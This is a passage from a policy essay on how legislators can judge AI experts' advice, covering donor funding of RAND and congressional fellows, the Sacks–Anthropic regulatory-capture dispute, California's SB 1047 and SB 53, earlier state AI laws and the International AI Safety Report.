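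RAND's work on biological weapons gives some evidence against this suspicion. For the final stage of the research that the House members had criticised, RAND recruited 15 groups of three people to plan a biological attack. According to Walsh (2024), all the groups could use the internet, and in each of four scenarios two groups could also use a chatbot. The study's abstract reports that the chatbots available at the time did not measurably change the risk. RAND publicised the work in its newsletter, in *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024).

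A think tank that wanted to alarm its donors would hardly have publicized that result. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025) shows that Open Philanthropy kept giving to RAND, including $2.5 million in May 2025. But this is only one study, and RAND published it when Congress was already watching. The study also had so few groups that it could have missed a moderate increase in risk.

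Donors can distort what legislators hear without changing any researcher's mind, by funding people who already agree with them. The economist Robin Hanson told Politico that many people in technology disagree with the warnings but lack the funding or organisations to answer them. A legislator who meets ten grantees of the same foundation may hear ten sincere opinions, but she shouldn't treat their number as a sign of how common those opinions are among experts, because the foundation helped determine how many she heard.

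### Donors who pay for advice inside Congress

Donors may also want influence for themselves. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* describes the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit. Open Philanthropy gave nearly $3 million to fund its first group of fellows. By October 2023, more than a dozen of these fellows were working on technology policy in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators who worked most closely with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow, who worked for a senator planning an AI licensing law, had come straight from OpenAI.

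A 1970 American law permits such arrangements, and other organisations also pay for congressional fellows. But Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, called the practice a conflict of interest and argued that fellows should not draft laws or brief legislators on subjects in which their backers have a stake. Horizon replied that it does not pursue particular policies, assign fellows to offices or screen applicants for their beliefs about AI. However, when Open Philanthropy described the programme in August 2022, it said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, and promised to value "ideological diversity".

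A fellow can have more influence than an outside expert with the same views. When a professor testifies, the legislator knows the professor is an outsider. A fellow works alongside the legislator's staff and may help decide which professors get a meeting. The legislator may then follow the fellow's advice without thinking about who pays the fellow.

It is hard to say how much the fellows changed. The offices that answered Politico's questions said that senators or senior staff made the decisions, but they would probably have said this even if the fellows had influenced them. One of the three fellows had little to do with AI policy, and Congress has not enacted the licensing plan. The evidence that donors gained access is much stronger than the evidence that they changed a law.

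Open Philanthropy also gave $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety some months before the centre organised the 2023 statement. The grant helped pay the organisers, and nothing suggests that it paid the signatories. It doesn't make Hinton's signature less sincere, but it helps explain why some expert opinions reach legislators in a well-organised form and others don't.

Critics also point out that Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. He moved that stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). He no longer stands to profit personally from those shares, but his charity will have more to spend on the causes he favours if Anthropic does well, so the transfer does little to address objections to his influence.

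### Sacks, Anthropic and regulatory capture

Besides attracting investors, warnings could help AI companies by leading to strict rules that keep out smaller competitors. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry turns regulation to its own advantage.

On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, had described himself as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. Sacks also said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a wave of state regulation that was hurting start-ups.

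Clark found the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed to SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI that the company had supported. The law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and Amodei said Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it had no reason to harm them.

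The exemption is a good answer to the charge about start-ups, but a company above the threshold can still be at a disadvantage. Suppose compliance costs every large developer $5 million a year. That is 1% of revenue for a company earning $500 million, and 0.07% for one earning $7 billion, which was Anthropic's annual rate at the time. The difference favours Anthropic, but 1% of revenue is unlikely to drive many companies out of a business that already requires enormous spending on computing.

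The suspicion is more plausible for licensing. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that a licensing system would entrench the few companies able to cope with it. Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to adopt one. But Clark of Anthropic opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". If Raji is right about who would benefit, he was arguing against his company's interest.

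Amodei took the suspicion into account. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reports that, when explaining Anthropic's support for SB 53, he said the company didn't want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of" doing so. Suspicion from people like Sacks can thus make a company's proposals less self-serving, even if those people are wrong about its motives.

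The argument resumed in August 2026. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) describes a podcast on which the investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Neither side has produced a recording, so the story is poor evidence of what Amodei wants. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading AI companies and give smaller ones an advantage.

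Baker also blamed Amodei's warnings for turning the public against AI and encouraging opposition to data centres. If he is right, the warnings harm the AI industry, including Anthropic, which needs data centres more than most companies do. Anthropic might still gain if the warnings impressed investors or if regulation hurt its rivals more. Its annual revenue rate grew from $7 billion to about $65 billion between October 2025 and August 2026, but Kahn attributes that partly to demand for its coding tools, and nobody has shown that warnings about extinction helped sell them.

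### The same test for sceptics

Legislators who ask what an expert gains from supporting regulation should ask the same about those who oppose it. Sacks is a venture capitalist (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*), and venture capitalists generally benefit when the start-ups they own face fewer rules. Baker is also an investor. The story about RAND's grant came partly from someone who worked on AI policy for a major technology company, which might have preferred NIST to choose a less demanding partner.

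Academic critics can have a stake too. Rumman Chowdhury, who co-founded the non-profit Humane Intelligence, welcomed the House letter as a sign that Congress was starting to see "how much measurement matters". Her organisation later endorsed the bill to create a federal centre for AI measurement, which could increase demand for the organisation's work. There is no evidence that this affected her opinion. But a legislator who doubts RAND because of a possible grant should also be slightly more cautious about RAND's critics.

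In November 2023 Yann LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, which released its models for download and had good reason to oppose restrictions on such releases. He said RAND's first report on biological weapons oversimplified what it takes to make one. He argued that a chatbot might save some time over a search engine but would not teach anyone the laboratory work. Two months later RAND's own experiment found no measurable increase in risk, which DailyAI took as confirmation that LeCun was right. The experiment tested planning, not laboratory work, so it confirmed his conclusion more than his reasoning. Still, a legislator whose caution led them to ignore LeCun because of his employer would have missed a good objection.

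### What can answer the suspicion

Experts can most easily answer the suspicion that they want funding by disclosing who pays them, since a legislator who finds out later may distrust everything they said. In April 2023, Jeff Alstott of RAND circulated a proposal for licensing AI that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staffers. He asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND explained that the proposal was unfinished, but the request made ordinary policy advice look like something to hide.

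Published accounts can still mislead readers who don't study them closely. Politico wrote that RAND had received over $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023, while Cruz put the amount at $16 million. The figures are similar but cover different gifts, since Politico's omits the one in October and Cruz's omits the one in May.

Disclosure also leaves the interest in place. Independent funding can remove it, at least if the money comes from a body that doesn't care whether researchers find a danger. Public grants with open competition and outside reviewers come fairly close to this, so the House members' demands about process would also help with the suspicion about donors. But governments have preferences about AI too, and Congress would have to provide much more than $10 million a year for researchers to do without private donors.

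An expert can also be more convincing when she says something that hurts her own side. Open Philanthropy's chief executive told Politico that there was "genuine and important expert disagreement" about existential risk from AI, which a foundation trying only to frighten Congress would have left out. Such polite concessions are easy to collect and do the speaker little harm, though, so a legislator should give more weight to an inconvenient research finding, such as RAND's.

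The most convincing experts have given something up. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI, but he was 75 and also thinking of retiring, so he gave up less than a younger researcher would have. Daniel Kokotajlo took a larger risk when he left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI later let him keep them.

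Sacrifices like these are strong evidence that someone is sincere but much weaker evidence that he is right, since people have also given up fortunes for mistaken beliefs. Ted Lieu, who had signed the 2023 statement, told Politico later that year that he believed the people warning of existential threats were sincere. He still wasn't sure that AI posed such threats, and he wondered why so few of these groups asked him to regulate facial recognition.

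### When physicists refused missile-defence money

Many American physicists once gave up research money. In 1983 President Reagan proposed a defence against nuclear missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative. In 1985 its managers were offering grants to universities. James Ionson, who ran that part of the programme, said openly that naming university researchers would help sell the programme to Congress. Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois responded by organising a pledge not to seek or accept its money.

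About 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had signed the pledge by May 1986, including more than half of the faculty in the twenty leading physics departments. They considered the programme technically dubious and likely to speed up the arms race. Signing could mean losing a large grant for a laser physicist, but a theorist who would never have applied gave up almost nothing. Still, it would be hard to accuse the signatories as a group of inventing objections for money, because the funding was for people who worked on the programme.

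The pledge's effect on Congress is harder to establish, and probably impossible to measure separately from other influences. Congress approved roughly four fifths of Reagan's request for the programme for 1985, three quarters for 1986 and two thirds for 1987. The 1987 decision came after the organisers had presented the signatures, but the share was already falling. A new deficit-reduction law and criticism from technical experts also put pressure on Congress to approve less. Actual spending still rose every year, so at most the pledge helped legislators who already had doubts to slow the programme's growth.

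AI researchers who warn of a danger and ask for money to study it are in the opposite position. A professor who supports a bill that creates research grants could still borrow part of the physicists' method by promising not to apply for any. That would make her endorsement more credible, but if many of the best researchers did the same, the grants would go to weaker researchers.

### Why an interest does not refute a claim

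An expert's financial interest matters most when a legislator has only the expert's word to rely on. The only evidence in the 2023 statement is who signed it, so doubts about the signatories' motives directly reduce its value. Other researchers can examine the method of a published experiment and repeat it, whoever paid for it. Better peer review would therefore help with the suspicion about money as well as the complaint about quality.

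Even when an expert with an interest in a bill offers only an opinion, a legislator should give that opinion less weight, not conclude the opposite. In the earlier calculation, an endorsement from an expert who gained from a bill still slightly raised the probability that the bill was good. Experts often have a stake in a subject because they know it well, and a legislator who listened only to people with nothing to gain would miss much of what is known about frontier AI.

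The dispute between Sacks and Amodei includes a policy argument that is separate from anyone's motives. Sacks says that a regulator would make AI models queue for approval and handicap the United States against China. Kahn answers that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them, and that China already has some stricter AI rules than the United States. Sacks could be right about the queues even if Amodei is sincere, and a law could be good even if it made Anthropic richer.

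At the end of 2025, RAND published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which argues that newer models do increase the risk, although RAND's earlier experiment had not detected an increase. Both findings may be correct, because AI models had improved greatly in two years. A legislator could still dismiss the newer finding because of RAND's donors, but RAND had the same donors when it published the earlier, reassuring one.

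## California's two frontier AI bills, with experts first divided and then convened

A legislator who trusts experts' motives may still find equally distinguished experts on both sides of a bill. This happened in California in 2024 with SB 1047, a frontier AI bill by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and exactly a year after the veto he signed SB 53, another frontier AI bill by Wiener.

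### What SB 1047 would have required

The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and needed more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have had to publish and follow a safety protocol, hire outside auditors, and take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. They would also have had to be able to turn off any model they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Companies that rent out computing power would have had separate duties. The attorney general could have sued offenders, and a new Board of Frontier Models would have overseen the developers.

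### Eminent researchers for and against

In August 2024 Hinton and Bengio wrote to California's political leaders in support of the bill, along with Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard. They argued that the next AI systems could do severe harm and that the bill was a light response to a risk of that size, since it mostly held large companies to safety testing they had already promised. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies later backed the bill. Some of them were contradicting their own employers, and the risk they took in doing so made their support more credible.

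Fei-Fei Li led the academic opposition. She is a Stanford computer scientist whose image collection, ImageNet, helped start the current wave of AI research. In an article for Fortune, she called the bill well-intentioned but said it would punish developers for what other people did with their models. She thought the shutdown requirement would discourage people from building on openly released models, and that universities and small companies would suffer most. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, argued that legislators should regulate the uses of AI instead of the technology. He pointed out that an electric motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* also lists Meta's chief AI scientist, LeCun, among the critics.

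The supporters mostly vouched that the danger was real, while Li mostly criticized the proposed remedy. A legislator could have taken Hinton's letter as a sign that the danger was credible and Li's article as evidence against the bill's viability, without deciding that either was wrong. She would have learned nothing by only counting eminent names, because in the earlier calculation one neutral expert's refusal to endorse exactly cancels another's endorsement.

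She could have checked some of the objections herself. By the time Li's article appeared, the shutdown requirement covered only models under the developer's control, so it did not apply to copies that other people had downloaded. It was much harder to predict what a court would count as reasonable care, and of the best-known experts on either side, only Lessig was a lawyer.

### What politicians did with the disagreement

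According to California Compute, the state senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024. Li's article and the letter from Hinton and Bengio appeared in August, and both houses approved the final version later that month despite the experts' disagreement.

Politicians on each side cited the experts who agreed with them. Wiener regularly named Hinton and Bengio in his announcements. After the veto, his office published a statement in which Hinton called the bill's approach "very sensible" and asked for legislation "with real teeth". Nancy Pelosi, former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, cited Li's article when she came out against the bill, and presented Li as California's leading scholar of AI. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* gives another explanation for her opposition, that Pelosi and other Californian politicians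 were nervous about offending large technology companies. If so, she was using Li's authority to support a position she held for other reasons, which Boswell calls the substantiating use of expertise.

Eight Californian Democrats in Congress also asked Newsom for a veto, including Zoe Lofgren, who had signed the House letter about AI safety research. They complained that the bill relied on standards for testing AI that did not exist yet, a complaint similar to the one in the House letter about the state of the research.

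### Newsom's demand for empirical evidence

Newsom (2024) did not mention Hinton, Li or any other individual expert when he explained his decision to the state senate in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. He accepted much of the supporters' case. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. But he objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used for critical decisions or in a high-risk setting.

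He added that a law for California alone "must be based on empirical evidence and science", and that this one lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He didn't explain what such an analysis would contain or what result would have persuaded him to sign. He mentioned the federal AI Safety Institute and his own agencies' studies of threats to the state's infrastructure as examples of the expert work he wanted.

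The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, found this hard to reconcile with the veto, because the bill would mainly have required anyone spending $100 million on a model to publish safety protocols and follow them. Newsom's appeal to ongoing research also resembles what Weiss called the tactical use of research. Business groups welcomed the delay, and CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, thanked him for the veto and said that work on regulating AI was "in its infancy". But if Newsom had only wanted to delay, he probably would not have commissioned the missing analysis and then signed a law a year later.

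### The experts Newsom chose

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he was working with Li and other researchers on guardrails for generative AI, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Li, the best-known academic critic of SB 1047, co-led the new working group advising Newsom on what should replace the bill. The other leaders were Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who runs the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

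The group also consulted supporters of the bill. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) thank 24 reviewers for comments on the draft, including Bengio and Lessig, who had both signed the August letter. Eight of the reviewers worked at law schools, so the group had advice on the technology and on whether its proposals would survive in court. It published the draft on 18 March 2025 and received more than 60 further comments. Academia, industry and non-profit groups each supplied at least a quarter of them. The group published the final version on 17 June.

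Newsom could have predicted some of the working group's advice. Li, Rishi Bommasani and several other members had already signed a statement on Stanford RegLab's website that used the dispute over SB 1047 to show that researchers did not agree on the evidence. It called for a "high evidentiary standard" before governments adopted policies that would be hard to reverse. In the meantime, it recommended more transparency from companies and better monitoring of harms, which became two of the working group's main recommendations. Hinton and Russell might well have given Newsom different advice. The members' agreement is therefore weaker evidence of what experts in general think than if someone without a stake in the result had picked them.

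### How a divided field agreed on a report

The members did not settle how likely a catastrophe is. Bommasani and colleagues report that some experts thought society-wide harm could come within months, while others thought it was decades away. The members looked instead for policies that would produce evidence about who was right. For example, both sides can accept a rule that companies must report dangerous incidents, because those who fear the worst want the state to have a warning and sceptics expect the reports to show few incidents.

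The experts also gave Newsom a broader definition of evidence than his veto message had suggested. They argued that sound policy can draw on historical cases, simulations and scientific reasoning, as well as on harm that has already happened. They wrote that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause great destruction. They described how tobacco companies suppressed independent research and energy companies withheld their own findings on climate change, and concluded that the state should trust companies' expertise but verify their claims. Some commenters on the draft thought these comparisons were unfair to AI companies, which publish safety reports voluntarily. Others pointed out that most of the cases were policy successes, and that failed regulation might also offer lessons.

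A short section on what had changed since the veto is the closest the report comes to a "trajectory analysis." OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists in one evaluation. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The final report included several of these findings that the draft did not, so the evidence of danger grew noticeably during the group's work.

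The report is a consensus statement about principles. It does not argue for or against any bill, so citing it as an expert endorsement of SB 53 would misrepresent it.

### What reached SB 53

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, ten weeks before the draft report appeared. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) then only stated an intent to legislate on frontier models, and said the eventual law might include the working group's findings. Wiener could not have known what those findings would be, but he probably reasoned that Newsom, having vetoed one bill for lack of science, would struggle to veto another that followed scientists Newsom had chosen.

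For some months the bill contained protections for whistleblowers and a plan for a public computing centre. Wiener added the transparency rules in July, the month after the final report, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The Assembly made further changes on 5 September. Most of the descriptions of duties below come from Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* and the legislature's analysis of the bill (California Legislature), and the computing threshold comes from ZwillGen.

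| What the working group recommended | What SB 53 contains | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Companies publish their safety practices and how they protect their models from theft | Large developers publish a framework covering both | Close |
| Companies publish the results of tests before release, including outside tests | Public reports summarise risk assessments and third-party evaluations | Close |
| Developers must report harmful incidents, and users may | Developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Close |
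| Protection for whistleblowers, perhaps including contractors | Protection for certain employees | Partial |
| Independent risk assessment, with legal protection for outside researchers | No compulsory audit and no such protection | Missing |
| Disclosure of how people use the models across the economy | No such duty | Missing |
| No general thresholds by company size, and none by computing power alone | A threshold of 10^26 operations, with the main duties limited to companies earning over $500 million a year | Largely contrary |

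The last row is the most surprising because it also concerns Newsom's main objection to SB 1047, which was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and adds a revenue threshold, so a small company with a dangerous model escapes most of the bill's duties. Bommasani and colleagues had warned about this, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer whose models matter a great deal. They accepted that exempting small firms makes sense if the aim is to help start-ups, and they thought computing power could serve as a first filter. But neither the veto message nor the experts' advice explains why SB 53 covers the companies it does.

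The gap on independent checks matters more for safety. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law holds companies to their published commitments but gives the state no systematic way to find out whether they keep them, so it has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The July version of the bill would have required outside audits from 2030, but the September amendments removed that requirement. The legislature thus left out much of the convened experts' advice on how to verify companies' conduct, although it adopted their advice to trust companies.

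### Whether the working group made the difference

Nearly everyone involved credits the group. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee told its members that SB 53 "seeks to implement the report's recommendations". *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office issued while the bill awaited Newsom's signature, traces it to "some of the world's leading AI experts". Cuéllar said the law reflected the report's principles, according to Datamation's *Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California’s First AI Safety Regulations*. But all of them had reasons to say so. Wiener was seeking a signature from the governor whose experts he had followed, and an adviser such as Cuéllar likes to see his advice become law. The July amendments are better evidence of the group's influence, because they came so soon after the report and match much of it.

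SB 53 was also a much weaker bill. It dropped the shutdown requirement, the Board of Frontier Models, the duties of computing providers and the duty to take reasonable care against catastrophes. Newsom said it "does a little, not enough", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. He might have signed a bill this mild in 2024 without any report. But the report recommended the kind of transparency approach that made the bill mild, so the experts may have helped to weaken it. They also gave Wiener a way to retreat from SB 1047 without seeming to give in to the industry.

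Industry opposition is harder to assess because it changed more than it shrank. The National Law Review described "massive pushback" against SB 1047 from technology groups. Anthropic supported SB 53, but some of the industry's largest companies still spent millions on a last-minute campaign against it (Industry Insider). Newsom therefore did not sign because the industry had stopped objecting. It is more plausible that a divided industry was easier to overrule and that companies had less to lose. Bommasani and colleagues noted that developers already produced much of the information they would have to publish.

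Federal policy had changed as well. In his veto message, Newsom could still cite the AI Safety Institute's work on national security risks, though he added that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. By May 2025, President Biden's order on AI was no longer in force and Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state regulation. When Newsom signed SB 53, he cited "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports. That absence explains why he wanted some law in 2025, but not why he got one about transparency, since a stricter law would have filled the federal gap better.

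The experts' recommendations survived mainly where companies had little to lose. If the experts' authority had been enough to pass the bill, their advice on audits and thresholds should have survived too. The experts probably supplied most of the bill's contents and gave Newsom political cover for signing it, while negotiation with the industry limited how far it went. Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, calls that year of negotiations "tumultuous".

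The working group did much less to persuade the legislature, which had passed SB 1047 without it. In both years, the hard step was getting Newsom to sign a bill that legislators had approved. California's legislature has not overridden a governor's veto in more than forty years. Expert advice is probably most useful to a campaign when it reaches the one person who can still stop a bill, especially if that person asked for it.

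Legislators also heard from experts directly. CalMatters' transcript *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025) covers a hearing on 27 May 2025, between the draft report and the final one. The chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, opened the hearing by citing developers and scientists who thought AI might soon match people at any task and feared catastrophe if people lost control of it. She said that talking with scientists who study these risks had given her hope. She also told the committee that it would hear about a range of harms, from "concrete and commonplace" to "more speculative".

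One of her witnesses, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, had reviewed the working group's draft. He told the committee that software used to judge defendants or job applicants often harms people because it works badly, while the concern about frontier models comes mostly from how well they work. A legislator who treated "AI experts" as a single group could have missed that distinction, which affects what a law should test for.

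### Academics in four earlier state laws

California's experience fits a wider pattern in state politics, where legislators agree more easily on disclosure rules than on stronger ones, and academics seem to help them agree on disclosure. Jacobson and colleagues surveyed state legislators in the winter of 2021–22 and studied AI laws that three states passed between 2019 and 2022. They sent the survey to 7,355 legislators and received replies from 129 offices in 44 states, a rate of about 2%, with no replies from California.

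The survey asked legislators to rank seven groups by how important it was to listen to them on AI. Democrats on average ranked academics and think tanks second on AI policy in general, and Republicans ranked them third. Both parties ranked them second on the ethical and social effects of AI and third on security and economic competition. The parties disagreed far more about private companies, which Republicans ranked one standard deviation higher than Democrats did.

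These results are encouraging for academics, but only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans took part. On a yes-or-no question, the margin of error for the difference between the parties would be about 18 percentage points, so the survey could easily have missed a real gap.

Two Colorado bills provide the clearest comparison. In 2021 the state's legislature considered a bill on AI in insurance pricing. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed it or asked for major exemptions, twelve civil rights and consumer groups supported it, and no academic testified. It passed on a party-line vote. A year later the legislature considered a bill to restrict facial recognition in schools and policing. All six academics who testified supported it, and only two witnesses opposed it. It passed with some Republican votes, including some from members who had fiercely opposed the insurance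 bill.

Jacobson and colleagues take this as a sign that academics can help build support across parties. But the bills also differed in whom they regulated and who opposed them. The insurance bill imposed duties on an established private industry with experienced lobbyists, while the facial recognition bill mainly restricted public bodies, and its chief opponent was a young company with little history of lobbying. Either difference could explain the votes even if the academics had no influence, just as a milder bill could explain Newsom's signature even if the working group had none.

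Academics and an industry with a financial stake were on the same side in the debate over Idaho's 2019 law on software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. The sponsor, a Republican, first wanted the state to require proof that such tools were free of racial bias. Opponents doubted that the bias existed, so he dropped that requirement and asked only that the public be able to see how the tools worked. The legislature then passed the bill unanimously. A computer science professor and the American Bail Coalition, whose members would lose business if courts released more defendants without bail, both played key parts in the debate. The coalition's director helped draft the bill and told legislators to make the tools public and let academics look for the bias.

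Without help from academics, Illinois passed a law in 2019 requiring employers to tell applicants if AI would analyse their video interviews. At one committee hearing, two of the three witnesses who registered support represented the Chamber of Commerce. Members of both parties voted for the bill. Two years later, an amendment required some employers to report the race of the applicants they interviewed and hired. A small group of Republicans voted against the amendment, even though it had no means of enforcement.

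Jacobson and colleagues suspect that early agreement on such mild rules was partly an illusion. Democrats may have seen them as a first step, and Republicans as an easy way to approve the use of AI and avoid anything stricter. In the survey, 67% of the Democrats and 38% of the Republicans wanted formal government regulation. As proposals became more demanding, lobbyists became better organised, and AI became more closely tied to subjects such as race and policing, the parties had more to disagree about, and an academic's testimony could settle less. The study's data stop in 2022, so its evidence for these later changes comes mainly from federal politics and opinion polls.

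The state senate passed the early version of SB 53 by 37 votes to 0, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Wiener then added the transparency rules. Although a group of experts convened by the governor had backed those rules, the senate's vote on the final version was not unanimous, with 29 in favor and 8 against (LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025)).

### Bills on who checks the companies

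Other bills have proposed the independent checks that SB 53 left out. In 2025 Jerry McNerney, another Californian senator, proposed SB 813, under which the state would have approved private organisations to certify AI models. Developers with a certificate would have gained some protection from lawsuits. Experts contributed more by supplying the idea behind the bill than by signing endorsements. Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar who had reviewed the working group's draft, had argued for years that governments should license competing private regulators.

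Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules on independence. The working group had called independent assessment essential, and people who commented on its draft had warned that AI evaluators lacked common standards. This gave her a good argument for the bill, but she could not claim the group's support because it had not endorsed any legislation. Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 became law in 2025.

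By June of that year, legislators in Illinois and New York were considering bills that combined published safety protocols with annual outside audits, according to Bommasani and colleagues. Hinton and Bengio supported the New York bill, which became the RAISE Act and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Their support had not saved SB 1047 from a veto, but it evidently still had value for the New York bill. New York's legislature passed the bill in June 2025, before SB 53 became law, and the governor signed it afterwards, so she could also point to California's example.

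## The International AI Safety Report and the search for a scientific consensus

The International AI Safety Report is an attempt to summarize expert knowledge for governments, on a much larger scale than Newsom's working group, which advised one governor about one state's laws. In November 2023, the governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, called for a shared scientific account of the most capable AI systems and their risks. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report gives legislators a review of the research to consult in addition to the signatures on the 2023 extinction statement, but it endorses no bill.

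### How the Safety Report is made

Yoshua Bengio chairs the project. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a writing team of over 30 people, most of them from universities and research institutes. Two of the writers, Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, also worked on California's report.

Outside specialists comment on early drafts. The combined draft then goes to an Expert Advisory Panel, whose members were nominated by 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. It also goes to senior advisers, among them Hinton, Stuart Russell, Arvind Narayanan and the economist Daron Acemoglu, and to reviewers from civil society and companies, which in 2026 included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The writers have full discretion over the content and use the comments they find appropriate.

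The British government commissioned the report, and its AI Security Institute provides the secretariat, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Bengio's institute in Quebec shares the administrative work. According to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any contributor or any government that supported it. A legislator can therefore cite the Safety Report as a careful summary by qualified people, but can't claim that 29 governments agree with any particular sentence in it.

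Where experts disagree, the International AI Safety Report describes the competing views. For example, it includes the views of economists who expect new jobs to replace those AI destroys and of others who expect large falls in employment and wages. Its summary doesn't indicate how many economists hold each view, so readers can't tell whether they are evenly split or only one dissents. For the period to 2030, the report uses forecasts and four scenarios from the OECD, which range from stagnation to faster progress than today's.

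The International AI Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt useless or harmful rules, while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. Which mistake is worse depends partly on values, so research alone can't settle it. Governments that disagree about regulation could also stop cooperating with the project if it made recommendations. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, endorsed SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as an individual. Legislators who associate him with both the report and the bills may not realize that the report supports neither bill.

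### How it differs from the climate panel

The usual model for this kind of work is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up in 1988. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes the IPCC's procedure to draw lessons for AI.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | A bureau of experts selects them from nominations by governments and organisations | The chair leads an independent team, and governments nominate only the advisory panel |
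| Governments' power over the text | They approve the summary for policymakers line by line, though scientists can veto changes | Their nominees comment, and the writers decide |
| Sources | Mainly peer-reviewed research | Any work the writers judge to be of high quality, with or without peer review |
| Review of the draft | Several rounds of outside review | Specialists, the advisory panel, senior advisers, companies and civil society |
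| Uncertainty | Fixed terms tied to probabilities, such as "likely" for at least 66% | Descriptions of competing views, forecasts and scenarios |
| Frequency | Six assessments in 37 years | Yearly, with shorter updates |
| Policy | Relevant to policy but not prescriptive | No specific recommendations |

The biggest practical difference between the IPCC's reports and the Safety Report is government approval. Governments negotiate the IPCC's summaries line by line, which is slow and gives them a chance to soften what they dislike. But a minister who later rejects a summary has to contradict a text that her own government approved, and countries are not supposed to reopen its findings in climate negotiations. Governments make no such commitment to the Safety Report. The United States commented on drafts of the 2026 edition and then declined to back the final text, which didn't delay publication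 and had few consequences for the American government.

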